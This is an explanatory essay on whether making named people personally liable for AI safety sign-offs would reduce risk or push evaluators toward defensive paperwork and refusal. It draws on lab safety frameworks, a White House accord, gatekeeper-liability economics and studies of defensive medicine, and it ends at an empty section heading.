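# Would Personal Liability for AI Safety Sign-off Make Systems Safer or Only Make Evaluation Defensive?

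## Who signs for AI safety and what personal liability means

A safety sign-off is a named person's written statement that an AI system, or the way a company manages its risks, is good enough for the next step, such as continuing to train a model, letting staff use it, selling it to the public, or using it in a hospital or bank. Engineers, accountants and building inspectors have signed similar statements for generations, and many of them can lose money or a licence if they sign carelessly. AI developers and the firms that assess them began doing so only recently. Some people now want whoever signs to be personally liable if the system causes harm.

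Someone who signs off on an AI system's safety judges only that the remaining risk is acceptable for one version of the system, for certain risks and under certain conditions. An evaluator might conclude that a model's filters reliably block advice on making weapons and have no opinion on whether the same model could break into a company's network. Some sign-offs are judgments that the model itself cannot do a certain dangerous thing. Others cover the safeguards around the model, and a signer can approve those while believing the model would be dangerous without them.

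Three kinds of people sign. A company officer at the developer approves training or release. The officer can see every test result and can stop the launch, but usually has a salary and shares that depend on not stopping it. An outside evaluator tests the system or reviews the safeguards for someone else, and sees what the developer chooses to show. A deployer, such as a radiologist who uses a scan-reading program or the executive who buys it for the hospital, puts the system to use. Deployers know their own patients or customers far better than the developer does but can rarely inspect the model, so they rely on what the officer and the evaluator have signed.

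That dependence can go wrong without anyone lying. In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, Desai (2026) describes a developer that hires a firm to assess its safety controls. The firm accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If major risks lay outside the scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. If the firm also helped to design the controls, it is assessing its own work. Desai wants evaluators to state who did the assessment, what they examined and what they left out. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so tighter rules on who may do this work could help her firm, but the problem she describes is real.

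### Who approves release at the leading developers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff recommends the safeguards a model needs, and may recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI Leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too.

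It is hard to tell from outside a company who made a given safety decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in July 2026 and divided its work among senior staff by subject, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached the Critical threshold, but the company had not said who made that decision. Before a court could hold a signer liable, it would have to establish who, if anyone, had signed off.

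Sign-offs may also become more frequent. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear engineers write, though OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, use by staff and release to the public. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Once staff use a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, the company guards against misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

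Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built its procedure around published reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and its main instruments are periodic Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Risk Reports include the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group of an earlier version, sets out when other people must look at a report:

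- If Anthropic goes ahead partly on a "marginal risk" argument (roughly, that its model adds little to the danger other developers' models already pose), the board must approve the report. So must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects a majority of the board.
- If the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report, an independent third party reviews it.

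In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says the veto points for the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust are among the few commitments in the policy that matter. He adds that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so outsiders still have to trust the company.

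### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The signatories, whom Mascellino (2026) lists in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They committed their companies to four layers of control over frontier models, meaning the most capable ones:

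1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release;
2. an internal team that checks those controls and sees that staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

The six well-known people who signed this promised a procedure and did not sign off on a model. Under the accord, the evaluator likewise judges the controls, which is a narrower task than judging whether the system is safe.

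The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

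The accord also sets no penalty for missing a date. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it to reporters as morally binding. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Desai adds that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an evaluator, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator who writes a careless report under the accord will therefore answer to the client and to existing general law.

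### The legal terms

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and so causing harm. The standard of care is the level of care courts expect, and for professionals they usually set it by what competent peers do. An evaluator would be negligent if she skipped a routine check on whether a model could reach the open internet, and the model then did so and damaged someone's systems.

Recklessness is worse than negligence because a reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it anyway, like an officer who reads the safety team's warning and then releases the model unchanged. Strict liability requires no fault, so a manufacturer whose bottle explodes in a customer's hand may owe damages no matter how carefully it inspected its bottles.

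False certification means signing a statement one knows to be untrue, and it can be an offence even if nobody gets hurt. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals, a chief executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison.

Personal liability falls on an individual, through damages, fines, loss of a licence or prosecution, as when a medical board strikes off a doctor. Enterprise liability falls on an organisation, as when a hospital pays for a nurse's mistake. The two often apply together, and an employer or insurer may end up paying what the individual owes.

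### The case for personal liability

Giorgos Tsetis argued for making AI executives personally liable in an October 2026 Fortune commentary (Tsetis, 2026). He co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. He argues that AI leaders can make billions from a decision while risking nothing of their own if it endangers the public, and that the fines their companies pay are small enough to be "just another line item". Executives can already be held personally responsible for misstating revenue to investors, and he sees no good reason to treat safety more gently.

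Tsetis argues that personal liability makes leaders worry about risks their safety checklist leaves out. He says they push staff to look for those risks, make sure bad news reaches them before middle managers soften it, and become willing to delay or refuse a launch when money is at stake. The responsibility kept him awake at night at Nutrafol, and he thinks that was a good thing. He answers the objection that liability would stifle innovation by saying that accountability earned the consumer trust his business needed.

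This is one successful founder's recollection, and a founder whose products did cause harm might remember it differently. But the legal background he describes is real. Supplements fall under US food law, and in 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a national supermarket chain, who was fined $250 over rodent contamination in a company warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the contamination, not that he intended it.

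Tsetis asks for a milder rule than the one used to convict Park. He wants consequences for executives who ship a system they know poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public, but not for every failure. He leaves open whether the consequences should be civil or criminal.

Most of that list describes recklessness or concealment. A rule against knowingly taking risks gives an executive little reason to worry about dangers nobody has found, a problem Tsetis does not discuss. It may even reward not looking, since an officer who never commissioned a test never knew the result. The sleepless worry about gaps in the checklist fits better with strict liability or with negligence, which depends on what the officer should have known. Tsetis's point about underfunded safety teams closes part of the gap, but a milder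 rule would still achieve less of what he argues for.

### Whether the law already does this

"Nothing yet holds the people at the top personally legally accountable," Tsetis writes. This is his opinion, and he does not review the statutes, so it does not settle whether any current law makes an individual liable for a frontier AI sign-off. It is reasonably clear that the accord adds no such law, and that California's 2025 frontier AI statute, the best-known state measure, puts its civil penalties on the developer. After the accord, Duball judged that even the liability of developers and deployers is hard to assess without concrete rules.

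The sentence goes too far if read literally, though, because older law that never mentions AI still applies to people who work on it. Someone who knowingly signs a false safety statement may face a claim for fraud, and in the United States an officer who personally commits a wrong does not escape liability merely because they acted for a company. But such claims are not based on a duty written for AI sign-offs, and a victim would have to show that one person's conduct caused the harm, which is difficult when several committees and executives were involved in the release.

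### The worry about defensive practice

The opposing worry is that liable signers will protect themselves first. A signer can work to reduce the chance of harm or the chance of being blamed for it. These efforts overlap, since the surest way to avoid blame for an accident is to prevent it. But when prevention is expensive or uncertain and a good-looking file is easy to produce, signers may put their effort into the file.

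The terms used here come from medicine, where researchers have studied defensive practice for decades. A professional practices defensively when she acts mainly to reduce her own legal risk and not to help the person she serves. Assurance means doing more than the case needs. For example, an emergency doctor orders a brain scan for a headache she is confident is harmless, because she would be sued over a missed bleed. Avoidance means doing less than the case needs, as when a surgeon declines to operate on a frail patient who might well benefit but might also die during surgery.

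The definition depends on motive, which is hard to observe, and a scan ordered out of fear will sometimes find a bleed. Researchers therefore tend to ask whether patients do better where doctors face more legal pressure and order more tests.

The same question applies to an outside evaluator who learns that she will be personally liable for the next AI agent she approves. She could respond in four ways, or combine them.

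- **Excess caution.** She fails the agent on thin evidence. She will miss fewer dangers, but she will also raise more false alarms, and readers may learn to discount her verdicts.
- **Paperwork.** She runs the same tests as before and writes them up at three times the length, with a record of every standard she followed.
- **Refusal.** She turns the job down, or takes only familiar systems with a long record. The developer then goes to someone less careful, or to nobody.
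- **Real risk reduction.** She goes looking for the failure that is not on the checklist, finds it, and will not sign until the developer has fixed it.

Tests, pages and refusals are easier to count than accidents that did not happen. The worst frontier AI accidents would be rare and very large, so it could take many years to tell whether the risk had really fallen.

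## What a signer gains and loses by approving, testing or refusing

The evaluator chooses among those four responses based on what she would gain or lose from each. A small model with made-up figures shows why the same evaluator might be too strict under one set of legal rules and far too lenient under another.

Begin with what would be best for everyone taken together. A developer wants to release an AI agent. A safe agent would bring a benefit V, and a dangerous one would do harm H. Let p be the probability that the agent is dangerous, given everything the evaluator knows. Release brings an average benefit of (1 − p)V and an average harm of pH, so it is worthwhile when

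(1 − p)V > pH, or equivalently p < V/(V + H).

If V is $1 billion and H is $20 billion, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At p = 3%, release does $970 million of good and $600 million of harm on average, so refusing would forgo a net benefit of $370 million. At p = 7%, release does $470 million more harm than good on average.

The evaluator faces a different sum. She gains b by approving instead of refusing, perhaps through a bonus or the client's next contract. If the agent does harm, a court may or may not hold her liable. Call the chance that it does q, and call what she would then lose L. She approves when b > pqL, or

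p < b/(qL).

Let b be $50,000 and L be $5 million, which is everything she owns. If q is 0.5, her limit is 2%. She turns away every agent with a risk between 2% and 4.8%, although society would be better off with them. But her limit moves a long way when q or L changes:

| Situation | q | L | Her limit | Against society's 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | $5 million | 2% | Too cautious |
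| Good paperwork makes a court less likely to blame her | 0.1 | $5 million | 10% | Too lax |
| Insurance pays nine-tenths of her loss | 0.5 | $500,000 | 20% | Far too lax |

The agent is the same in all three rows. An evaluator with both the paperwork and the insurance has a limit of 100%, so she would sign for anything.

Lawyers call someone in the signer's position a gatekeeper. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines "gatekeeper liability" as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant can by declining to approve a fraudulent client's books. The term fits AI sign-off only loosely, since most developers of dangerous systems would be mistaken, not dishonest, but an evaluator can similarly disrupt a release by withholding approval.

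### Lowering the harm or lowering the blame

The evaluator can also do more work before she decides. Suppose p is 1.5%, low enough that she and society both favour release, and she has time for one more task. Her expected loss from signing is 1.5% × 0.5 × $5 million, or $37,500.

The signer could run another test. Suppose it exposes a flaw, the developer repairs it, and p falls to 1.25%. Her expected loss falls by 0.25% × 0.5 × $5 million, so the test is worth $6,250 to her. It is worth $50 million to society because it lowers the probability of a $20 billion harm by 0.25 percentage points.

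She could instead spend the time improving her written record. If this cuts q from 0.5 to 0.4, it is worth 1.5% × 0.1 × $5 million, or $7,500, to her. It is worth nothing to society, because the agent is as dangerous as before. If the two tasks take equal time, she will choose to improve the record.

The test reduces harm, while the record reduces blame. The record also makes testing less attractive, because once q is 0.4, the same test saves her only $5,000.

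In this model, a larger penalty does not change which task is worth more to her. The test cuts p by a sixth and the record cuts q by a fifth, so the record is worth more whatever L is. If L doubles to $10 million, the test is worth $12,500 to her and the record $15,000. Her limit also halves to 1%, so she now refuses an agent whose release would have been worth $685 million on average. A larger penalty can still increase the total amount of testing, since both tasks are worth more to her, but only if her fee rises enough to keep her willing to sign.

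Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this kind of problem in general. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes say that teachers will drill the basic skills that the tests cover and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In another example, a homeowner hiring a builder can easily measure when the job is finished, but not the builder's courtesy and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in that case is a flat fee with no bonus for speed, even if the builder does not mind risk.

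A court can read an evaluator's file, but it has much more trouble judging how hard she looked for failures that nobody had listed. If that search is what makes sign-off valuable, the builder example suggests that holding her liable based on the file may be worse than not holding her liable at all.

That conclusion needs two assumptions that may not hold here. The first is that the signer will do some useful searching without any legal threat. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and need incentives only beyond it, which is plausible for many safety researchers but less so for a firm that sells assessments in bulk. The second is that searching and documenting compete for her attention. If writing out the argument for safety makes a gap easier to notice, then rewarding the record also encourages the search. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best reward for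 the measurable task rises when that task makes the other one easier.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer benefits from giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An evaluation firm could have one person compile the record and answer for it, while a colleague on a fixed salary looks for failures. The signer would then be relying on the colleague's work.

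### What makes a court more or less likely to blame her

The record is valuable only because the evaluator cannot be sure what a court will expect of her. If everyone knew exactly which tests counted as reasonable care, she could run them and stop worrying about liability.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out what such uncertainty does. They took up the subject again in Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In one of their illustrations, a railway's sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway can cut the risk by running fewer trains or buying better spark arresters, but does not know how much risk a court will tolerate. Uncertainty pulls its behaviour in two directions:

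- The railway may escape liability even if it is careless, so it does not feel the full benefit of preventing fires. This encourages too little care.
- Each extra precaution lowers the chance that the court will make it pay for any fire that still happens. This encourages too much care, because the railway saves money even where the precaution prevents very little.

Suppose the railway takes slightly more risk than is best for society. It will be too careless if the extra harm multiplied by the chance of escaping liability is larger than the whole harm multiplied by the increase in the chance of liability. If the second product is larger, it will be too careful. Risk aversion strengthens the pull towards caution.

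Calfee and Craswell also show that even if courts are as likely to be too harsh as too lenient, defendants will usually be too careful, except when the best level of risk is close to zero, where they tend to be too careless. The worst AI accidents may well fall under that exception, because the larger the harm H, the closer to zero society wants the risk to be.

At worst, a railway trying to impress a court installs too many spark arresters, which still prevent some fires. An AI evaluator can impress a court with a document that prevents no harm. Writing it takes time she could have spent testing, so her over-compliance may do more harm to society than it appears to.

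*Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998), a survey of this literature, describes an argument by Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady against the view that uncertainty leads to excess care. Suppose the best height for a fence around a cricket ground is ten feet, but a court wrongly requires eleven. If an owner whose fence is below eleven feet must pay for every injury, he will build the higher fence. But that fence would not have stopped balls that clear eleven feet. If he must pay only for injuries from balls that pass between ten and eleven feet, the extra foot costs him more than it saves, so he builds a ten-foot fence.

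So much depends on whether a court asks if the missing precaution would have prevented this particular harm. The question is much harder to answer for an AI agent than for a cricket ball, because nobody may know whether one more week of testing would have caught the failure. Schwartz suspects that when the question is hard, courts skip it and make the defendant pay for all the harm. If he is right, an evaluator has a stronger reason to protect herself. He also warns that there is little evidence on how often courts make these errors or how people respond to them, which greatly limits the theory's practical use.

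The effect of testing on q matters at least as much. In the example, the test left q at 0.5. If a court gave her even slight credit for the test, so that q fell to 0.48, the test would be worth $7,500 to her, as much as the record. With any more credit, she would prefer to test.

Testing can also make her easier to blame. Suppose the test leads to one repair but leaves a note in the file about a second problem that nobody could pin down. If the agent later does harm, a lawyer will find the note. If the note raises q to 0.6, her expected loss is 1.25% × 0.6 × $5 million, or $37,500, the same as before, even though the test has made the public $50 million better off.

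The same difficulty arises in finance. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that gatekeepers should report suspicions about their clients to a regulator in return for immunity. If courts read the immunity narrowly, an underwriter who reports a suspicion has shown that it saw "red flags", and may have to investigate harder than if it had noticed nothing. If courts read it broadly, the underwriter has less reason to keep investigating after reporting. Tuch still favours the proposal, but he doubts it is easy to prove that gatekeeper liability is worth adding to the liability of the wrongdoers themselves.

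Other legal doctrines lower q for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) criticises one of them, *in pari delicto*, which US courts use to block professional negligence claims against a gatekeeper when the client was at fault.

A legislature could instead make liability independent of the record. *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) proposed making financial gatekeepers strictly liable for securities fraud damages that their clients pay, with no defence of having checked diligently. Gatekeepers could limit their exposure by agreeing to a percentage of the damages and disclosing it. If the evaluator's liability were strict in this way but still limited to her own $5 million, q would be 1 whatever the documents showed, and the test would be worth $12,500 to her. But her limit for approving would fall to 1%, and she would refuse the agent even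 after the repair unless the developer paid her more than $62,500 to take the risk.

### Why the size of the disaster drops out

The evaluator's rule does not include the harm, H, because a court can collect only what she has. It could order her to pay $20 billion, but if she has $5 million, she loses $5 million whether the agent ruins one company or a thousand.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 after an accident. That person will take the same care as if the most he could owe were $30,000. In deciding whether to take up an activity, he compares what it pays with the cost of care plus the chance of an accident times his own assets. The socially correct comparison would use the whole harm instead of his assets. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant because it could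 never pay for the billions in losses the plant could cause.

Holding the benefit V at $1 billion, consider three agents:

| Harm if the agent is dangerous | Society's limit | Evaluator's limit |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 33% | 2% |
| $20 billion | 4.8% | 2% |
| $200 billion | 0.5% | 2% |

She is far too strict with the first agent and four times too lenient with the third. A regulator could correct her limit for any one agent. For example, a gain of about $119,000 from approving would raise her limit to 4.8%, but it would also make her much too lenient with the agent that could do $200 billion of harm, the one the public worries about most.

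Shavell goes through several remedies, and each has a drawback:

- **Compulsory insurance.** Someone who must insure against the full harm pays for it through the premium. For the agent with a 1.5% risk and a $20 billion harm, a fair premium would be about $150 million for one signature, and only the developer could pay it. The scheme works well if the insurer can see how careful the evaluator is. If it cannot, she has no reason to be careful at all. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements may also shut out people with few assets who ought to be allowed to take part.
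- **Liability for someone richer.** If her employer or client is liable too, and can control what she does, more money is at stake and they have reason to supervise her.
- **Criminal penalties.** The threat of prison can influence people who have little left to lose financially, though it is a costly punishment for society to use.
- **Direct regulation.** A regulator can require specific precautions before the activity goes ahead, but only those it knows enough to specify.

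The standard of liability also matters. Shavell shows that under strict liability, people with few assets take little or no care, and take more as their assets grow. Negligence gives a stronger incentive, because a person who takes reasonable care owes nothing. If the law named one test as reasonable care, and a court could reliably tell whether the evaluator had run it, running it would save her the whole $37,500, six times what it saved her before. She might then run it even though she could never pay for the disaster it prevents. This is probably the best theoretical argument for writing down what evaluators must do, but it covers only dangers the rule's writers have thought of.

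### Refusing, and charging more to sign

An evaluator who refuses gives up b and takes no legal risk. The people who would have benefited from the agent will probably never hear of her decision and will not sue.

This creates a problem for reforms that try to make evaluators independent. Tuch lists financial dependence on clients among the well-known flaws of gatekeeper liability. The obvious remedy is to pay the evaluator the same fee whatever she concludes, but this reduces b, her gain from approving instead of refusing. If her fee is fixed and the client's goodwill is worth $10,000, her limit falls to 0.4%. If b is zero, she never signs, because she would be taking on risk for no gain. Independence and personal liability are both reasonable aims, but together they push towards refusal unless she also loses something by wrongly refusing.

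She could also sign and charge more. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) argues that gatekeepers will raise prices to cover their exposure, and that this could backfire when they cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones. With q = 0.5 and L = $5 million as before, suppose half of the evaluator's clients have agents with a 0.5% risk and half have agents with a 3.5% risk. Signing costs her $12,500 on average for a careful client and $87,500 for a risky one. If she cannot distinguish them, she must charge everybody about $50,000. Careful developers may decide that a signature is not worth four times what it costs her to provide and do without one. If they do, she is left with the risky clients and has to raise the price again.

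Hamdani weighs this against the main benefit of gatekeeper liability, that it gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor clients and stop misconduct. If the evaluator can find out cheaply which developers are careful, she can charge them less, and liability will reward their care. If finding out is expensive or the developer controls what she sees, the higher price may mostly drive away careful developers.

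### What the model leaves out

The calculation so far leaves out the evaluator's conscience. Suppose harm would distress her as much as losing $1 million, whether or not anyone blamed her. The test would then save her $8,750, while the record would still save only $7,500, so she would test first. Her limit would fall from 2% to about 1.4%, so she would not sign for the agent as it stood, at 1.5%. Conscience makes her more cautious and leads her to use her time better. It may also be the one part of her calculation that grows with H, if a bigger disaster would trouble her more.

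Reputation could make a signer stricter, because a public failure might end her career, which adds to L. It could also make her more lenient, because being known among developers as reasonable brings in work, which adds to b. *Intermediaries Revisited* notes repeated allegations of laxity, self-dealing and collusion against even the most established certifiers, although economists have sometimes hoped that certifiers who want repeat business will protect their reputation for accuracy.

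Most people are also risk-averse, which the arithmetic leaves out. When she signs for the agent at 1.5%, she takes a 0.75% chance of losing everything she owns, and she would probably pay much more than $37,500 to avoid that risk. Risk aversion lowers her limit and makes her more likely to refuse. It also makes her want insurance, which raises her limit and makes her less likely to refuse once she has it.

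The figures for society are also too simple, because they assume that a refusal loses the whole $1 billion benefit for good. The developer may fix the agent and release it three months later. If that delay would cost only $100 million, society's limit falls to about 0.5%, and the evaluator's 2% limit, which looked too cautious, is too lenient. So how strict she should be depends on whether her refusal ends the project or delays it.

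An evaluator rarely decides alone. *Multiple Gatekeepers* observes that most business transactions involve several gatekeepers, whose ability to deter fraud may depend on one another. The White House accord has four layers of control at each company. If each layer could block a release, the strictest person would decide, and the company would refuse more often than the model predicts. But the people at each layer may assume that someone else has already checked, and may expect a court to spread the blame. In that case q falls for all of them, and an agent could pass all four layers without anyone checking it as carefully as one worried person would have.

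## Extra tests and procedures: the evidence from medicine

The evaluator in the last section's example spent her time on work a court would credit, even when it made nobody safer. Doctors have faced similar pressure for decades, and for them that work is often a test. A patient's lawyer is much more likely to question a doctor for skipping a scan than for ordering one. Since the 1990s, economists have tried to measure how much extra care this pressure produces and whether it helps patients.

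Estimates of how much defensive medicine adds to health spending vary widely. In 2010 Tom Price, a congressman and orthopaedic surgeon who later became US health secretary, suggested that it accounted for as much as 26 cents of every dollar spent on health care. *How Much Does Fear Malpractice Lawsuits Drive Health Care Costs* (The Fiscal Times, 2018) reports that few people took the figure seriously. In 2009 the Congressional Budget Office had projected that an aggressive package of liability reforms would cut health spending by only 0.3% through less defensive medicine, according to RevCycleIntelligence, a trade publication on hospital finance. Part of the gap arises because Price was guessing at the total amount of defensive care, while the Budget Office was estimating how much of it one package would remove.

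### What doctors report about themselves

In May 2003 David Studdert of Harvard and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits, including emergency medicine, neurosurgery and obstetrics. Of the 824 respondents, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 92% said they ordered extra tests, procedures or referrals, according to Fox News' *Doctors Malpractice Fears Hurt Health Care*. In a later national survey of neurosurgeons, *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, 72% said they ordered scans purely for defensive reasons, 67% said they did so with laboratory tests, and 66% with consultations with other doctors.

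These surveys show that the fear is common, but they don't reliably show how much care it adds. A doctor who orders one needless scan a year may count the same as a doctor who orders one every morning. *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims* notes that the Pennsylvania figure covers everyone who practised defensively "sometimes or often".

The survey's timing probably raised the number too. *Practicing Defensive Medicine Not Uncommon* reports that Studdert chose Pennsylvania because claims and rising premiums had hit it particularly hard, and that he ran the survey shortly after several insurers had left the state. Doctors whose premiums had just jumped were already thinking about lawsuits. Many also wanted legislators to limit lawsuits, and a high number supported their argument.

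Doctors may also be wrong about their own motives. They order tests because patients ask for them, because they like to be thorough, because colleagues do the same and because tests bring in money. A doctor with all of these reasons may cite fear of lawsuits because it is easier to admit than wanting the fee. Removing that fear would prevent only the tests that doctors would not have ordered without it.

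Asking doctors about particular orders comes closer to measuring how much care is defensive. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* cites a study that classed 28% of doctors' orders, but only 13% of costs, as at least partly defensive. The defensive orders were therefore cheaper than average, and the "at least partly" category must include much care that doctors would have ordered anyway.

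Self-reports can also miss defensive care. Doctors once used a careful history and examination to decide which patients with back pain needed an MRI scan. The neurosurgeon survey suggests that the scan is becoming a standard part of the first assessment. A young doctor who orders it because everyone does will not describe it as defensive, even if fear of lawsuits started the habit.

Surveys are more useful when doctors' fears are matched to what they actually do. *Malpractice Claim Fears and the Costs of Treating Medicare Patients* combined five survey questions into an index of fear and linked each doctor's score to the costs of that doctor's patients in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over. More fearful doctors had more expensive patients. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that emergency departments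 admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain where malpractice claims were more common. But anxiety might make a doctor both fear lawsuits and order many tests, and places with many lawsuits may differ in other ways. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where the law changed for the same doctors.

### Heart patients and the reforms of the 1980s

American states have passed several waves of laws to make malpractice suits less threatening. The most important measure is the damage cap, usually a limit on non-economic damages, which compensate for pain, suffering and similar losses that have no market price. Under a $250,000 cap, for example, an injured patient can still recover all her medical bills and lost wages, but no more than $250,000 for her suffering.

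Because some states adopted caps and others did not, researchers can compare how care changed in the two groups. If spending on heart patients grew by 10% in states without a new cap and by 5% in states with one, they attribute the five-point difference to the cap. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that spending would have grown at the same rate in both groups if no state had changed its law. Researchers cannot check that directly, but they can check whether spending grew at the same rate in both groups before the caps.

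Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied all elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Malpractice reforms that directly reduced liability pressure on doctors, such as caps on damages, lowered spending on these patients by 5% to 9%. Deaths and complications did not change substantially. Kessler and McClellan concluded that the care doctors had cut was defensive and had done patients little good.

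The result became the standard evidence for caps, but its timing is a problem. In 1984 Medicare was switching from reimbursing hospitals for whatever they spent to paying fixed prices set in advance. Spending could fall further in states whose hospitals had been expensive, whatever their malpractice law. The Congressional Budget Office ran the same analysis on hospital spending in general and at first found a similar drop, 5.2%. Once it accounted for hospital prices before the payment change, the drop shrank to 1.6%, which it could not distinguish from zero.

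In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, Paik, Black and Hyman also found a fall after the 1980s caps, similar in size to Kessler and McClellan's, when they used similar control variables. The fall shrank almost to nothing when they added more controls.

Adding controls does not always make an estimate more accurate. For example, studies often adjust for the number of illnesses on a patient's record, but doctors who test more also record more illnesses, so the adjustment could hide part of the effect of testing. Even so, a result that depends this heavily on the choice of controls is weak support for a national cost estimate.

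### The caps of the 2000s

Nine states, including Texas, Florida and Ohio, adopted damage caps between 2002 and 2005, which let researchers study the effects of caps again with better data. Using county-level data, Paik, Black and Hyman found no significant change in Medicare's hospital spending (Part A), but spending on doctors' services and outpatient care (Part B) rose by 4% to 5%. Medicare sets its prices largely on a national basis, so the increase reflects more care rather than higher prices. If caps reduce defensive medicine, Part B spending should have fallen.

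Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black (2017), in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine*, looked at individual patients to find out what was going on. They used a random 5% sample of Medicare, about two million people a year from 1999 to 2011, and compared the nine states with 20 that had no cap. They concentrated on the tests and heart procedures that doctors most often describe as defensive. All three kinds of test became more common after a cap:

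| Test | Yearly rate per 1,000 patients in the nine states | Estimated change after a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Heart stress tests | 96 | up 4.9 (about 5%) |
| MRI scans | 88 | up 2.6 (about 3%) |
| CT scans | 190 | up 6.0 (about 3%) |

Invasive heart procedures seem to have become less common. Catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages, fell by about 4%. So did operations to reopen or bypass blocked arteries. Moghtaderi and colleagues found no change in deaths.

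A companion paper by the same group offers an explanation. When a doctor suspects blocked arteries, she can start with a stress test, which is safe but sometimes ambiguous, or go straight to a catheter, which is more precise but riskier. After caps took effect, doctors investigated the same share of patients as before, but more often started with the stress test. They were also less likely to follow it with a catheter or to go on to open the arteries. Doctors seem to have become more willing to accept an uncertain result. If so, the defensive practice was using the invasive procedure to be certain, and counting only tests would give the wrong direction for the effect.

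The evidence that testing rose is not very strong, though. Stress tests may already have been increasing faster in the cap states before the caps. When Moghtaderi and colleagues allowed each state its own trend, the rise in CT scans disappeared. When they compared each state with a blend of similar states, stress testing rose in six but fell in three. As for the invasive procedures, a large trial in 2007 found that stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, did not prevent heart attacks or deaths in stable patients, and doctors in the cap states may have responded to it more than others did. The finding that testing did not fall overall still holds.

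Other studies have produced mixed results. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a January 2026 review by Courtemanche and Garuccio, covers more than 100 findings. In one 2016 study it includes, caps on damages reduced X-ray orders from office visits. A recent study by Michael Ellenbogen and colleagues, also in the review, found no effect on testing in North Carolina and Tennessee, which limited non-economic damages in 2011. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps have produced no clear change in diagnostic testing. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals tend to favour caps, so one would expect the funding to encourage a finding that caps reduce testing.

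### Emergency departments under a gentler standard

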